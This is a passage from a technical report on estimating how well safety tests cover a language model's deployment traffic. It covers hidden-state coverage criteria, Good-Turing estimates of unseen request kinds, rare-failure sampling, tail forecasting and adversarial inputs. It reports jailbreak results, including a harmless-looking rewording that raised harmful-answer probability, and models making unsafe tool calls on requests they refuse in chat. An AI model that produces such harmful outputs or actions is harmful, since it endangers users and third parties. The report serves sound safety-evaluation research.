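Neuron coverage gives a neuron that responds to punctuation as much weight as one that helps the model recognise a dangerous request. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the activity that matters for safety. They use hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. RACC works in four steps:

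1. The tester collects a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm to be tested.
2. The tester runs these prompts through the model and records the hidden states in four middle layers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the 64 directions in each layer along which the hidden states differ most.
3. Each test prompt gets an activation score for every direction. The score is v · (h − μ), where v is the direction, h is the prompt's hidden state and μ is the average hidden state of the calibration set.
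4. The tester converts the activation scores into six coverage scores and averages them over the four layers.

Three of the coverage scores treat each direction separately. The simplest is the share of the 64 directions on which at least one test prompt has an activation score above 5. Another is the share of directions that are among the two strongest for at least one test prompt. The third divides each direction's range into ten levels of intensity and gives the share of levels that the test prompts reach.

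The other three scores measure combinations. The first is the share of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions that at least one prompt activates together. For the other two, the tester sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters, then measures the share of clusters that the test prompts reach and the share that have a test prompt unusually far from the centre.

Some of the directions have a recognisable meaning. In Vicuna, an open model, the prompts with the highest scores on the strongest direction were about deception, such as spreading fake news or manipulating online reviews. Other directions corresponded to workplace harassment and weapons. But the prompt that added most to the coverage of pairs of directions was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions at once, and therefore 276 pairs.

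### How RACC compares with neuron criteria

Wei and colleagues started with a set of harmful prompts, added different types of prompt, and measured how much coverage increased. They compared RACC with five neuron criteria on two public collections of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench. The table gives the average increase for three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Prompts added | SORRY-Bench: RACC | SORRY-Bench: neuron criteria | OR-Bench: RACC | OR-Bench: neuron criteria |
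|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Paraphrases of existing prompts | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce harmful content it has learned to refuse. On SORRY-Bench, the neuron criteria rose more than RACC when Wei and colleagues added successful jailbreaks. RACC's main advantage is that it barely rises when someone pads a test set with harmless prompts, whereas the neuron criteria rose most in that case. Plain neuron coverage barely rose, because it was already at 99% or more before they added anything.

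Wei and colleagues found the same difference when they used the scores to select half of a pool of test prompts. Half of the pool consisted of paraphrases or harmless prompts. On SORRY-Bench, RACC's combined score found 70% of the useful prompts, while the neuron criteria found 25%. Random selection would have found about 50%.

RACC measures only the variety of harmful requests. This helps someone choosing safety tests, but it means RACC can't replace an estimate of the uncovered mass of all requests. Its score, like a neuron coverage score, is also not a probability.

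### What the calibration set leaves out

RACC can reveal gaps only relative to its calibration set. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B contains 4,096 numbers, and RACC reduces it to scores on 64 directions. If a new category of harm differs from the calibration prompts only in other directions, the difference does not affect those scores. RACC also assigns every test prompt to the nearest of its 32 clusters, so a new kind of request can't form a new cluster.

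Wei and colleagues measured this dependence by dividing the ten categories of OR-Bench into five pairs. They calibrated RACC on one pair at a time, then scored three sets of 100 prompts, with each set drawn from two categories. Compared with the set drawn from the calibration pair, the combined score was 10% lower for the set with one category outside that pair and 25% lower for the set with both outside it.

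They reasonably take this as evidence that RACC measures the intended concepts, but it also means that tests of unfamiliar harms score worse than tests of familiar ones. A laboratory that calibrated RACC on two categories might reach full coverage without testing the other eight, and the score would not show the omission.

The size of the calibration set mattered less than its content. Ten prompts were too few to separate good test sets from padded ones, but 20 largely restored the expected ranking. Larger sets made the differences clearer, but adding prompts from the same categories would not cover a missing category.

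### Activation patterns as kinds

The Good–Turing estimate needs no calibration set. A laboratory could apply it inside a network by treating each activation pattern as a kind and using a log of randomly sampled requests instead of a set of written tests. This would estimate the probability that the next request produces a pattern not found in the log.

*DeepGauge* defines a suitable pattern, the set of the k most active neurons in each layer. In the small example, with k = 2, inputs 1 and 2 both have the pattern {A, B}, while input 3 has the pattern {B, C}. One of the three inputs has a pattern that occurs only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input has a new pattern is 1/3. Neuron coverage was 50% for the same outputs, but it does not estimate this probability.

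No published study appears to have applied Good–Turing to activation patterns. *Forking* (2026) comes close by applying it to text. It estimates how likely a context from the training data is to be followed by a continuation that never followed it in that data. The estimates correctly tracked how this probability changed with the context's frequency, but they were too low overall.

The laboratory would run all million requests in the invented log through the model, record each one's pattern and count the singletons as before. To estimate the uncovered mass, it would also run the safety training data through the model and find which logged patterns never occur there.

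Storing activation patterns instead of full hidden states can keep storage manageable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 prompts. At that rate, a million requests would take about 650 terabytes. A pattern that records only the most active neuron in each of 32 layers would take about 64 megabytes for the same million requests.

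Choosing how detailed the patterns should be is harder. Wei and colleagues used the number of patterns with k = 1 as one of their neuron criteria. On SORRY-Bench, Qwen 2.5 produced 200 patterns. That number rose by exactly 25% whichever type of prompt they added and did not change when they replaced some prompts with others, as would happen if every prompt had its own pattern. In that case, the Good–Turing estimate would be 100%. On OR-Bench, the same model produced only about eight patterns, so very few could be singletons.

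RACC's 32 clusters would be too coarse, like the 14 harm categories mentioned earlier, and would probably give an estimate of the uncovered share close to zero. The laboratory could use distances between hidden states instead of patterns or clusters, just as it could use distances between embeddings.

Hidden states might work better than ordinary embeddings because they can reflect both a request's topic and how the model will treat it. Zhou and colleagues grouped the hidden states of Llama 2 7B for 800 prompts. In the last layer, ordinary questions, refused harmful requests, and jailbreaks formed separate clusters. In an early layer, the refused requests and jailbreaks were still grouped together.

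This is weak evidence that the clusters reflect the model's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues made the jailbreaks by adding automatically generated strings to the end of the harmful requests, so the clusters may partly reflect those unusual endings. A laboratory would still need to compare safety verdicts for pairs of similar requests, as it would with any other way of sorting requests.

Another difficulty is that retraining changes the hidden states. If a laboratory sorted requests with the old model and then with the retrained one, its estimate could change even if the requests and the safety data stayed the same. Using one fixed model for all the sorting would make the estimates comparable, but the resulting kinds would reflect how that model processes requests, which may differ from how the retrained model does.

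## From uncovered inputs to failures

To learn how much of the uncovered mass is dangerous, a laboratory has to run the model on uncovered requests and judge the responses.

### Splitting the failure probability

The overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates on uncovered and covered requests:

failure rate = U · f(uncovered) + (1 − U) · f(covered)

Here U is the uncovered mass. Setting f(uncovered) to 1 assumes that the model fails on every uncovered request, which gives an upper limit, but usually a very loose one. Suppose the laboratory tested its model on requests from the invented log and got these results, which are also invented.

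| Part of the invented log | Requests | Failure rate | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered kinds | 969,000 | 0.2% | 1,938 |
| Uncovered kinds that occur at least twice | 22,000 | 0.2% | 44 |
| Uncovered singletons | 9,000 | 0.3% | 27 |

The model fails on 2,009 requests in a million, or 0.20%. If the laboratory assumed that every uncovered request fails, it would estimate 32,938 failures per million, or 3.3%, which is 16 times too high. It would also work on the wrong problem, because covered requests cause 96% of the failures here. Even perfect training on the missing kinds of request would prevent only 71 of the 2,009 failures.

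### Failing singletons

Those rates describe requests in the log. The laboratory also wants to know how often the model will fail on kinds of request that appear in neither the log nor the safety data. The Good–Turing argument extends to this question, but the extension below is this report's own calculation and does not come from a published paper.

The laboratory estimated how much training on the log would leave uncovered by leaving out one request at a time and counting only the 9,000 uncovered singletons. To estimate failures instead, it runs the model on those 9,000 requests and counts the ones that fail. If 27 fail, the probability that the next request is of an entirely new kind and makes the model fail is about 27/1,000,000.

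To see why, write f(k) for the probability that the model fails on a request of kind k. Over many possible logs, and with both sums restricted to kinds absent from the safety data, the averages are:

- failing mass still unseen = Σ p(k) f(k) (1 − p(k))^n
- failing singletons divided by n = Σ p(k) f(k) (1 − p(k))^(n−1)

These are the sums for the missing mass with each term multiplied by f(k). Since f(k) is never more than 1, the bias still lies between 0 and 1/n. The laboratory needs to run each request only once, because a request on which the model fails half the time adds half a failure on average, which is the right amount.

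Because the count of 27 is small, chance could noticeably shift the estimate. If failing kinds have the same ratio of pairs to singletons as the whole log, the typical error is about 7 in a million, and the failing mass is probably between 13 and 41 in a million. If none of the 9,000 requests had failed, the estimate would be zero, and the 95% upper confidence limit on the average failing mass would be about 3 in a million.

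For comparison, all 9,000 singletons together gave an estimate of 0.9%, or 9,000 in a million. For a service with a billion requests a day, that would mean 9 million possible failures a day, compared with 27,000 expected ones.

When failures are this rare, mistakes in judging the responses can easily outnumber them. A judge model that wrongly flags 0.3% of safe responses would report 27 failures among 9,000 requests even if the tested model never failed. People can read those 27 responses and throw out the false alarms. Failures that the judge missed are harder to find, because they are among the 8,973 responses that passed.

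The estimate also applies only to the model the laboratory tested. Training on the log could change how the model handles the kinds of request still missing from it, for better or worse. To measure this, the laboratory could train on half of the log and test the new model on kinds of request that occur only in the other half.

### Does refusal carry over to other languages?

The invented failure rate of 0.3% is based on the assumption that the model handles most new kinds of requests well. How well real models handle them depends on how far safety training carries over to inputs unlike its examples. Researchers usually test this by taking harmful requests that a model refuses and changing one feature, such as the language.

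Safety training in English carries over only partly to other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of training text but by only 20% in languages with little. A systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), concludes that transfer from English is unreliable.

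*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the pattern of activity inside models that accompanies a refusal in English. When the harmful prompts were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, less than 10% of that pattern's strength remained in most combinations of language and model. A model might still refuse in Hausa through some other internal mechanism, so this figure isn't a failure rate.

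A laboratory can measure transfer more directly by leaving some languages out of safety training on purpose. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) applies safety training in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tests in those four languages and six others. The same design would work for any feature people can label, including topic and tone.

### Does refusal carry over to actions?

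Many products now let a model call tools, which are functions that can send money, open a patient's file or change a grade. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a request in chat also refuse to carry it out with tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests in three matched versions: one for chat, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as a trade without the required approval. The table gives the results for tools without added pressure.

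| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Refusals in chat carry over poorly to tool calls, since the values in the last column are much closer to those in the column before it than to zero. The last column would be all zeros if refusals carried over perfectly, and the two columns would be equal if a refusal in chat revealed nothing about the tool call. For Qwen3, a request the model refuses in chat is almost as likely to lead to an unsafe call as any other harmful request.

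A model can have a low rate of unsafe tool calls because it rarely calls tools, not because it judges requests well. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same pattern in larger models. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no tool call in 74% of interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2, and this difference explained most of Claude's apparent advantage.

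Instructions also matter a good deal. In *Mind the GAP*, the share of interactions in which GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden call rose from 31% to 73% when the instructions stressed safety. In Gupta and colleagues' test, a safety reminder cut the rate in the last column of the table from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how much the internal refusal signal affects unsafe tool calls. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal was associated with unsafe calls in all five. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all. This is a reason for caution about the African-language result, which relies on a similar signal.

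Other tests found smaller effects. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) studied models that accept images and found that every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher when it could use tools. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6's rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

Refusals can also become rarer without any increase in harm. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna gave harmful answers to 2.7% of plainly harmful prompts on its own and to 1.3% inside a drug-research agent, while its explicit refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7%. Counting missing refusals as failures would have made the agent seem much less safe.

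None of these comparisons shows that tool calls were absent from the models' safety data, so they may not measure failures on uncovered kinds of input. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) addressed this by training small models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. It then tested them with tools on 296 harmful behaviours that the training had also left out.

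The training sometimes carried over. In three combinations of model and training method, harmful calls became less common, and the models still made 95% to 99% of the harmless calls. Llama 3.2 3B also became safer, but the share of harmless calls it made fell to 80.7%. Two other models stopped making harmless calls, and another produced repeated tool-call markers. Each result comes from a single training run, so the variation between models may be partly luck.

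Assuming that every uncovered request fails is therefore too pessimistic, but the failure rate on a new kind of harmful request can still be anywhere from about 1% to more than 50%. Most new requests are harmless, so they add much less to the overall failure rate. If 1% of the uncovered requests in the invented log were harmful and the model failed on 52% of those, they would add 0.016 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or about 160 failures per million requests.

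### Facts that nobody can infer

A model can handle an unfamiliar harmful request if it resembles familiar ones. But resemblance doesn't help with some questions. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict someone else's.

For such arbitrary facts, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves a minimum rate of error. In its setting, each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With probability at least 99%,

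error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is.

The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, is a Good–Turing estimate of how often questions come up that the data never answered. A calibrated model offers dates about as often as its training data do, and on one of these unanswered birthday questions, its date will be wrong 364 times out of 365. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

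That figure leaves out the correction terms, which are large for small datasets. With a million examples, the third term is 11.8 percentage points and 2/E is 0.5 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees only that the error rate is at least 7.7%, even if δ is zero. A singleton rate of 1.2%, as in the invented log, would not guarantee any errors. The third term doesn't fall below one point until N reaches about 230 million.

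The bound applies to base models, which have had only pretraining and tend to be well calibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question makes no errors but has a large δ. Later training can make a model more likely to answer this way, but the paper argues that common benchmarks encourage guessing because they give no credit for admitting ignorance.

Safety training differs from memorising birthdays in two ways. Harmful requests have a lot in common, so examples of some are informative about others. A model can also refuse nearly any request, just as it can say "I don't know". If it refuses everything, it never gives a harmful answer, whatever the singleton rate, though it would be useless. The uncovered mass therefore doesn't imply a minimum failure rate. An arbitrary policy, such as a list of banned products with no pattern, might be an exception.

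### Rare failures on a single prompt

A model that answers a prompt safely in one run may still give a harmful answer in another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For OLMo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

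Ten thousand samples per question is expensive, and it still can't measure a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling needs fewer. The tester draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, that fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. Each failure counts with the weight

(probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability of the answer under the proposal).

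Suppose the original model fails once in 100,000 answers and the proposal fails once in ten. A thousand answers from the proposal would contain about 100 failures. If each failure is 10,000 times less likely under the original model than under the proposal, its weight is 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000)/1,000, or one in 100,000. A thousand answers from the original model would probably contain no failures.

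Angell and colleagues made their proposals by shifting a model's internal activity away from refusal, which requires access to the model's weights. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. Because each estimate took little computation, they could also compare results across 25 rewordings of each question, written by another model.

Harmless-looking rewording raised the chance that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes from 1.3 in 10 million to 28%. The higher figure was for the worst of the 25 versions, which asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". Any sensible division by meaning would treat these as one kind of request, yet their failure probabilities differ by a factor of about two million. Testing one written prompt per kind therefore reveals little about how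 often the model fails on that kind. Failing singletons avoid this problem on average, because each uses a real user's wording.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained the model to use it as the proposal and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. They tested it on models with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters because checking the answers on larger ones would have taken too much computation.

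Importance sampling has a version of the unseen-species problem. Suppose a model can fail in two different ways, each with a probability of one in a million, and the proposal distribution makes only the first more common. The tester will see the first failure often and the second almost never, so the estimate will usually be one in a million instead of two in a million. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. In the rare sample that includes the second failure, its very large weight makes the estimate far too high.

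The method also works on inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often a random input would make a very small model produce a particular next token. Wu and Hilton searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then corrected their estimate for the search. This worked better than ordinary sampling for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, but it fails when the search can't find any input that triggers the token.

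In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note that the estimate is then often zero. Wu and Hilton's alternative avoids zeros by extrapolating from the model's internal activity, but it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the choice should depend on how harmful each mistake would be, since an underestimate can hide a real danger and an overestimate causes a false alarm.

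*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model, without a proposal model, and repeatedly shifts compute to the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in a failure. It therefore takes less compute to measure rare failures on prompts the tester already has, but the method can't supply kinds of prompts the tester has never seen.

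### Forecasting the worst request

A laboratory can try to predict the worst request in a large deployment from a much smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability of each test request, the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities are informative even if no response in the test fails, because they distinguish a request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure from one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

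The forecast has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a risk score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of test requests that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer requests.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent's magnitude shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the requests become ten times rarer. A straight line means that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in rarity. One request in 10,000 should then reach 10^−2.67, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%.

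Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, it was that close in 72% of cases. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

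These tests were favourable in that, for each substance, one model wrote all the requests from one instruction, so the small and large samples contained the same mixture of requests. Jones and colleagues say they did not study changes in the mixture, and that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real requests from *WildChat* that are labeled toxic in the dataset. They computed the risk score from the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the worst of 2,050 others by a factor of about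 60.

They split the forecast's error into three main parts. The first is random noise in the highest scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The second arises because the forecast assumes a straight line, while the true tail may bend up or down. The third arises when the evaluation set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of request, which always makes the forecast too low.

The third part is the missing mass again. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will almost certainly contain no such prompts, while a deployment with ten billion will contain about 100. The ten highest scores in the test all come from other kinds of prompt, so a line through them gives no information about this kind, however well it is fitted.

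Schwarzer and Niekum's result on toxic prompts doesn't prove that missing kinds of prompts caused the errors, because curvature can cause the same errors. The direction of the error also depended on the number of test prompts. In a separate check with one small model and a similar score, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, those from 5,000 were slightly too high, and those from 25,000 were much too high.

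They address this by changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the error. To stop the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous, they block any adjustment meant to raise a risk score.

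They tested this in two artificial settings where a rare, risky kind of input was usually missing from the small test. In one, a language model had to keep a password secret. Retraining cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, while training the model directly to lower its risk scores cut it by a factor of less than 6. In the other, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Retraining cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance, which cut it by a factor of 15.

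On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, which reduces the typical forecast error by a factor of about 1.8. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 prompt sets held out from training.

Training against a risk score may improve the score without improving the model. In earlier runs on the toxic prompts, the retrained models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count the improved forecasts from those runs. In the password game, they checked for leaks later in the reply, where the risk score would have missed them, and found none in 8,064 replies from each retrained model they sampled.

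Retraining also requires examples of the rare kind of request. In the password game, the simulated deployments contained the dangerous prompts even when the small tests did not, so the model could learn to handle them. Retraining helps a laboratory that has one large collection of requests and will need many forecasts from small collections, but it doesn't help with a kind of request that appears in no collection.

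### What a clean test result is worth

If a model passes every test, the laboratory has no failures to count. Kaur calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses: that the model's failure rate on the tested kind of prompt is p, and that it is half of p. Each safe response is slightly more likely under the lower rate, so n independent safe responses multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by

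[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

With p = 1%, each safe response multiplies the odds of the less safe hypothesis against the safer one by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, so the odds halve after 138 safe responses. Halving p roughly doubles the number of prompts needed.

| Higher failure rate p | Clean prompts to double the odds of p/2 | Clean prompts to multiply them by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
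| 0.01% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that a laboratory could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. With that many, a clean result can't double the odds if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She claims that a larger benchmark would be the wrong tool for a danger that rare, though she doesn't claim that any particular danger is.

The second column matters when releasing an unsafe model would be much worse than delaying a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the laboratory needs to shift the odds by a factor of 100 before release. That takes 915 prompts for a failure rate of 1%, but more than 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%.

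These numbers depend on the choice of p/2 as the alternative. Doubling the odds would take only 69 clean prompts if the alternative to a 1% rate were zero, and 687 if it were 0.9%. Kaur chose a halving because safety reports commonly claim an improvement of that size. A run of 100,000 clean results still shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, but it can't settle whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or half that.

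The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Kaur's correction for shared templates raises the 138 prompts to about 262 if there are ten prompts from each template and the correlation within each template is 0.1. The assumption fails altogether when an attacker adapts to the model's responses.

For new kinds of request, a usage log lets the laboratory reach the limit with fewer model runs. The invented log has a million random requests, but only the 9,000 uncovered singletons can add to the count of failing singletons, so the laboratory needs to run the model only on those. If the model handled all 9,000 safely, that would double the odds that the failing mass still unseen was 0.7 in a million rather than 1.4 in a million. Doing the same for the overall failure rate, using unsorted random requests, would take about a million runs.

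## Inputs chosen by an adversary

If the model were trained on the invented log, an estimated 0.9% of ordinary requests would still be of uncovered kinds, and about 27 in a million would be of such a kind and also make the model fail. Both figures are averages over the deployment distribution. Someone who wants the model to fail draws requests from a different distribution, which may contain only requests that the model mishandles.

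Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it. Even so, the overall failure rate may hardly change. If one request in 100,000 comes from an attacker and every attack succeeds, the attacks add at most 10 failures per million to the 2,009 in the invented log.

### How much the uncovered mass can grow

Write p(k) for the probability that an ordinary request is of kind k, and q(k) for the probability that an attacker's request is. Suppose no kind is more than λ times as likely under q as under p. Then, with both sums over the uncovered kinds,

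Σ q(k) ≤ λ Σ p(k).

The uncovered mass therefore grows at most λ-fold, so with λ = 10, the 0.9% becomes at most 9%. An attacker reaches that limit by making every uncovered kind of input ten times as likely and covered kinds correspondingly less likely.

Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, note that this condition is equivalent to rejection sampling. An attacker with λ = 10 could have produced the same mix of requests by taking ordinary ones and throwing away nine in ten. Such an attacker is selective but sends only requests that ordinary users sometimes send.

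If attackers send a share s of the logged requests, p(k) is at least s · q(k), so λ is at most 1/s. This limit is 10 when attackers send a tenth of the traffic, but 100,000 when they send one request in 100,000. Multiplying 0.9% by 100,000 gives far more than 100%, so the bound is uninformative in that case. The argument also applies only to attackers who are already in the traffic and keep behaving the same way.

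The same inequality holds for failures when each term is multiplied by the failure probability f(k), so a failure rate of 27 in a million becomes at most 270 in a million. Here λ has to limit individual inputs, not just kinds of input, because an attacker can also choose the wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewording one question could change the failure probability by a factor of about two million.

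A weaker assumption lets a few kinds become much more than ten times as likely. Let A be the average of the ratio q(k)/p(k) over the attacker's requests, which equals Σ q(k)²/p(k) over all kinds. Writing q(k) as [q(k)/√p(k)] · √p(k) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, with both sums over the uncovered kinds,

Σ q(k) ≤ √(A · Σ p(k)).

With A = 10, the 0.9% becomes at most 30%, and the 27 failures in a million become at most 1.6%. This bound also shrinks more slowly as coverage improves, because dividing the uncovered mass by 100 divides the bound by only 10.

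A bell curve shows why the weaker assumption is useful. Moving the curve by one standard deviation makes some extreme values arbitrarily many times more likely, so no λ is large enough. But A is only about 2.7, which implies that a region with a probability of 0.9% before the move has a probability of at most 16% afterwards. The actual maximum is 8.6%, so the bound is correct but loose.

Some limit of this type is unavoidable. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) studies a learner that classifies inputs one at a time while an adversary picks the distribution of each. It proves that the learner can succeed on every sufficiently simple class of rules if and only if sets that are rare under some fixed distribution stay rare under every distribution the adversary may pick. Otherwise,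 there are infinitely many separate regions that the adversary can make reasonably likely. The adversary can then move among them as in a binary search, and the learner keeps making mistakes even if the right answer depends on a single cutoff.

If nothing limits which requests an attacker can send, the uncovered mass can be as high as 1. The attacker can send one uncovered kind of request every time, whether the uncovered mass in ordinary use is 0.9% or one in a billion. Forecasts of the worst request in a large deployment have the same weakness, because they extrapolate from ordinary requests.

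### Random and informed search

The probability of 27 in a million sounds low because it describes a random search. If the model fails on each random try with probability x, it takes ln(0.5)/ln(1 − x) tries to have an even chance of at least one failure, or about 25,700 here. Someone who already knows an input on which the model fails at least half the time has at least an even chance on the first try.

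Partial knowledge falls between these extremes. If someone knows that all the failures lie in a class containing one ordinary request in 1,000, each request they try is 1,000 times as likely to fail when they search only that class. The table shows how much this shortens the search.

| How many times likelier failing requests become | Chance of failure per try | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
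| 1 | 0.0027% | 25,700 |
| 10 | 0.027% | 2,570 |
| 100 | 0.27% | 256 |
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 25 |
| 18,500 | 50% | 1 |

These figures count only failures on kinds of request that appear in neither the log nor the safety data. If failures on every kind of request were counted, random requests would produce one after about 345 tries, but the laboratory could find most of those failures in its own log.

The table also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone who guesses passwords without repeating any. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. After 900 wrong guesses, the next has a 1 in 100 chance. The list of wrong guesses is itself valuable, and the attacker could sell it.

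Many rare failures are harder to defend against than one common failure with the same total probability. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004) cites a theoretical argument by Anderson that a large number of low-probability vulnerabilities favours the attacker. Suppose the 27 in a million is split equally among 1,000 kinds of failure, and the laboratory tests 10 million random requests and fixes every kind it finds, which would be about 237. An attacker who sends 100,000 random requests, a hundredth as many as the laboratory, would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one failure before the fixes and would still have an 87% chance after them.

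If a single kind of failure accounted for the whole 27 in a million, the laboratory would almost certainly find it, and fixing it would leave the attacker no failures to exploit.

### Using logged attacks as the sample

Since the trouble comes from sampling the wrong distribution, a laboratory could try collecting the attacks it has detected, sorting them into kinds and counting the singletons, which are attacks whose kind appears only once. Suppose it has logged 10,000 attacks and 1,500 are singletons. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next attack is of a new kind is then 15%, if the same attackers carry on in the same way.

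The probabilities of different attacks probably won't stay fixed. Littlewood and colleagues write that the attacker's role is sometimes "to invent that which has not been thought of". They expect attackers to learn about a system as they work and to give up on methods that seem exhausted, so the probabilities never stabilize. If attackers abandoned every method in the log of past attacks, all of next month's attacks would be new, whatever the estimate had been.

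Some evidence suggests that attackers change their approach as they go. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers recorded their activity. The paper proposes that attackers go through a learning phase, a standard attack phase and an innovative attack phase. A log from the standard phase might contain few singletons (attacks seen only once) just before the students began inventing new attacks.

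Attackers also copy each other. If someone publishes each of the 1,500 singleton attacks and one other person tries it, the log grows to 11,500 attacks and has no singletons. The estimate drops to 0%, although attackers are as inventive as before. Leaving out one user at a time corrects for people who repeat themselves, but not for copying, because the copies come from different users.

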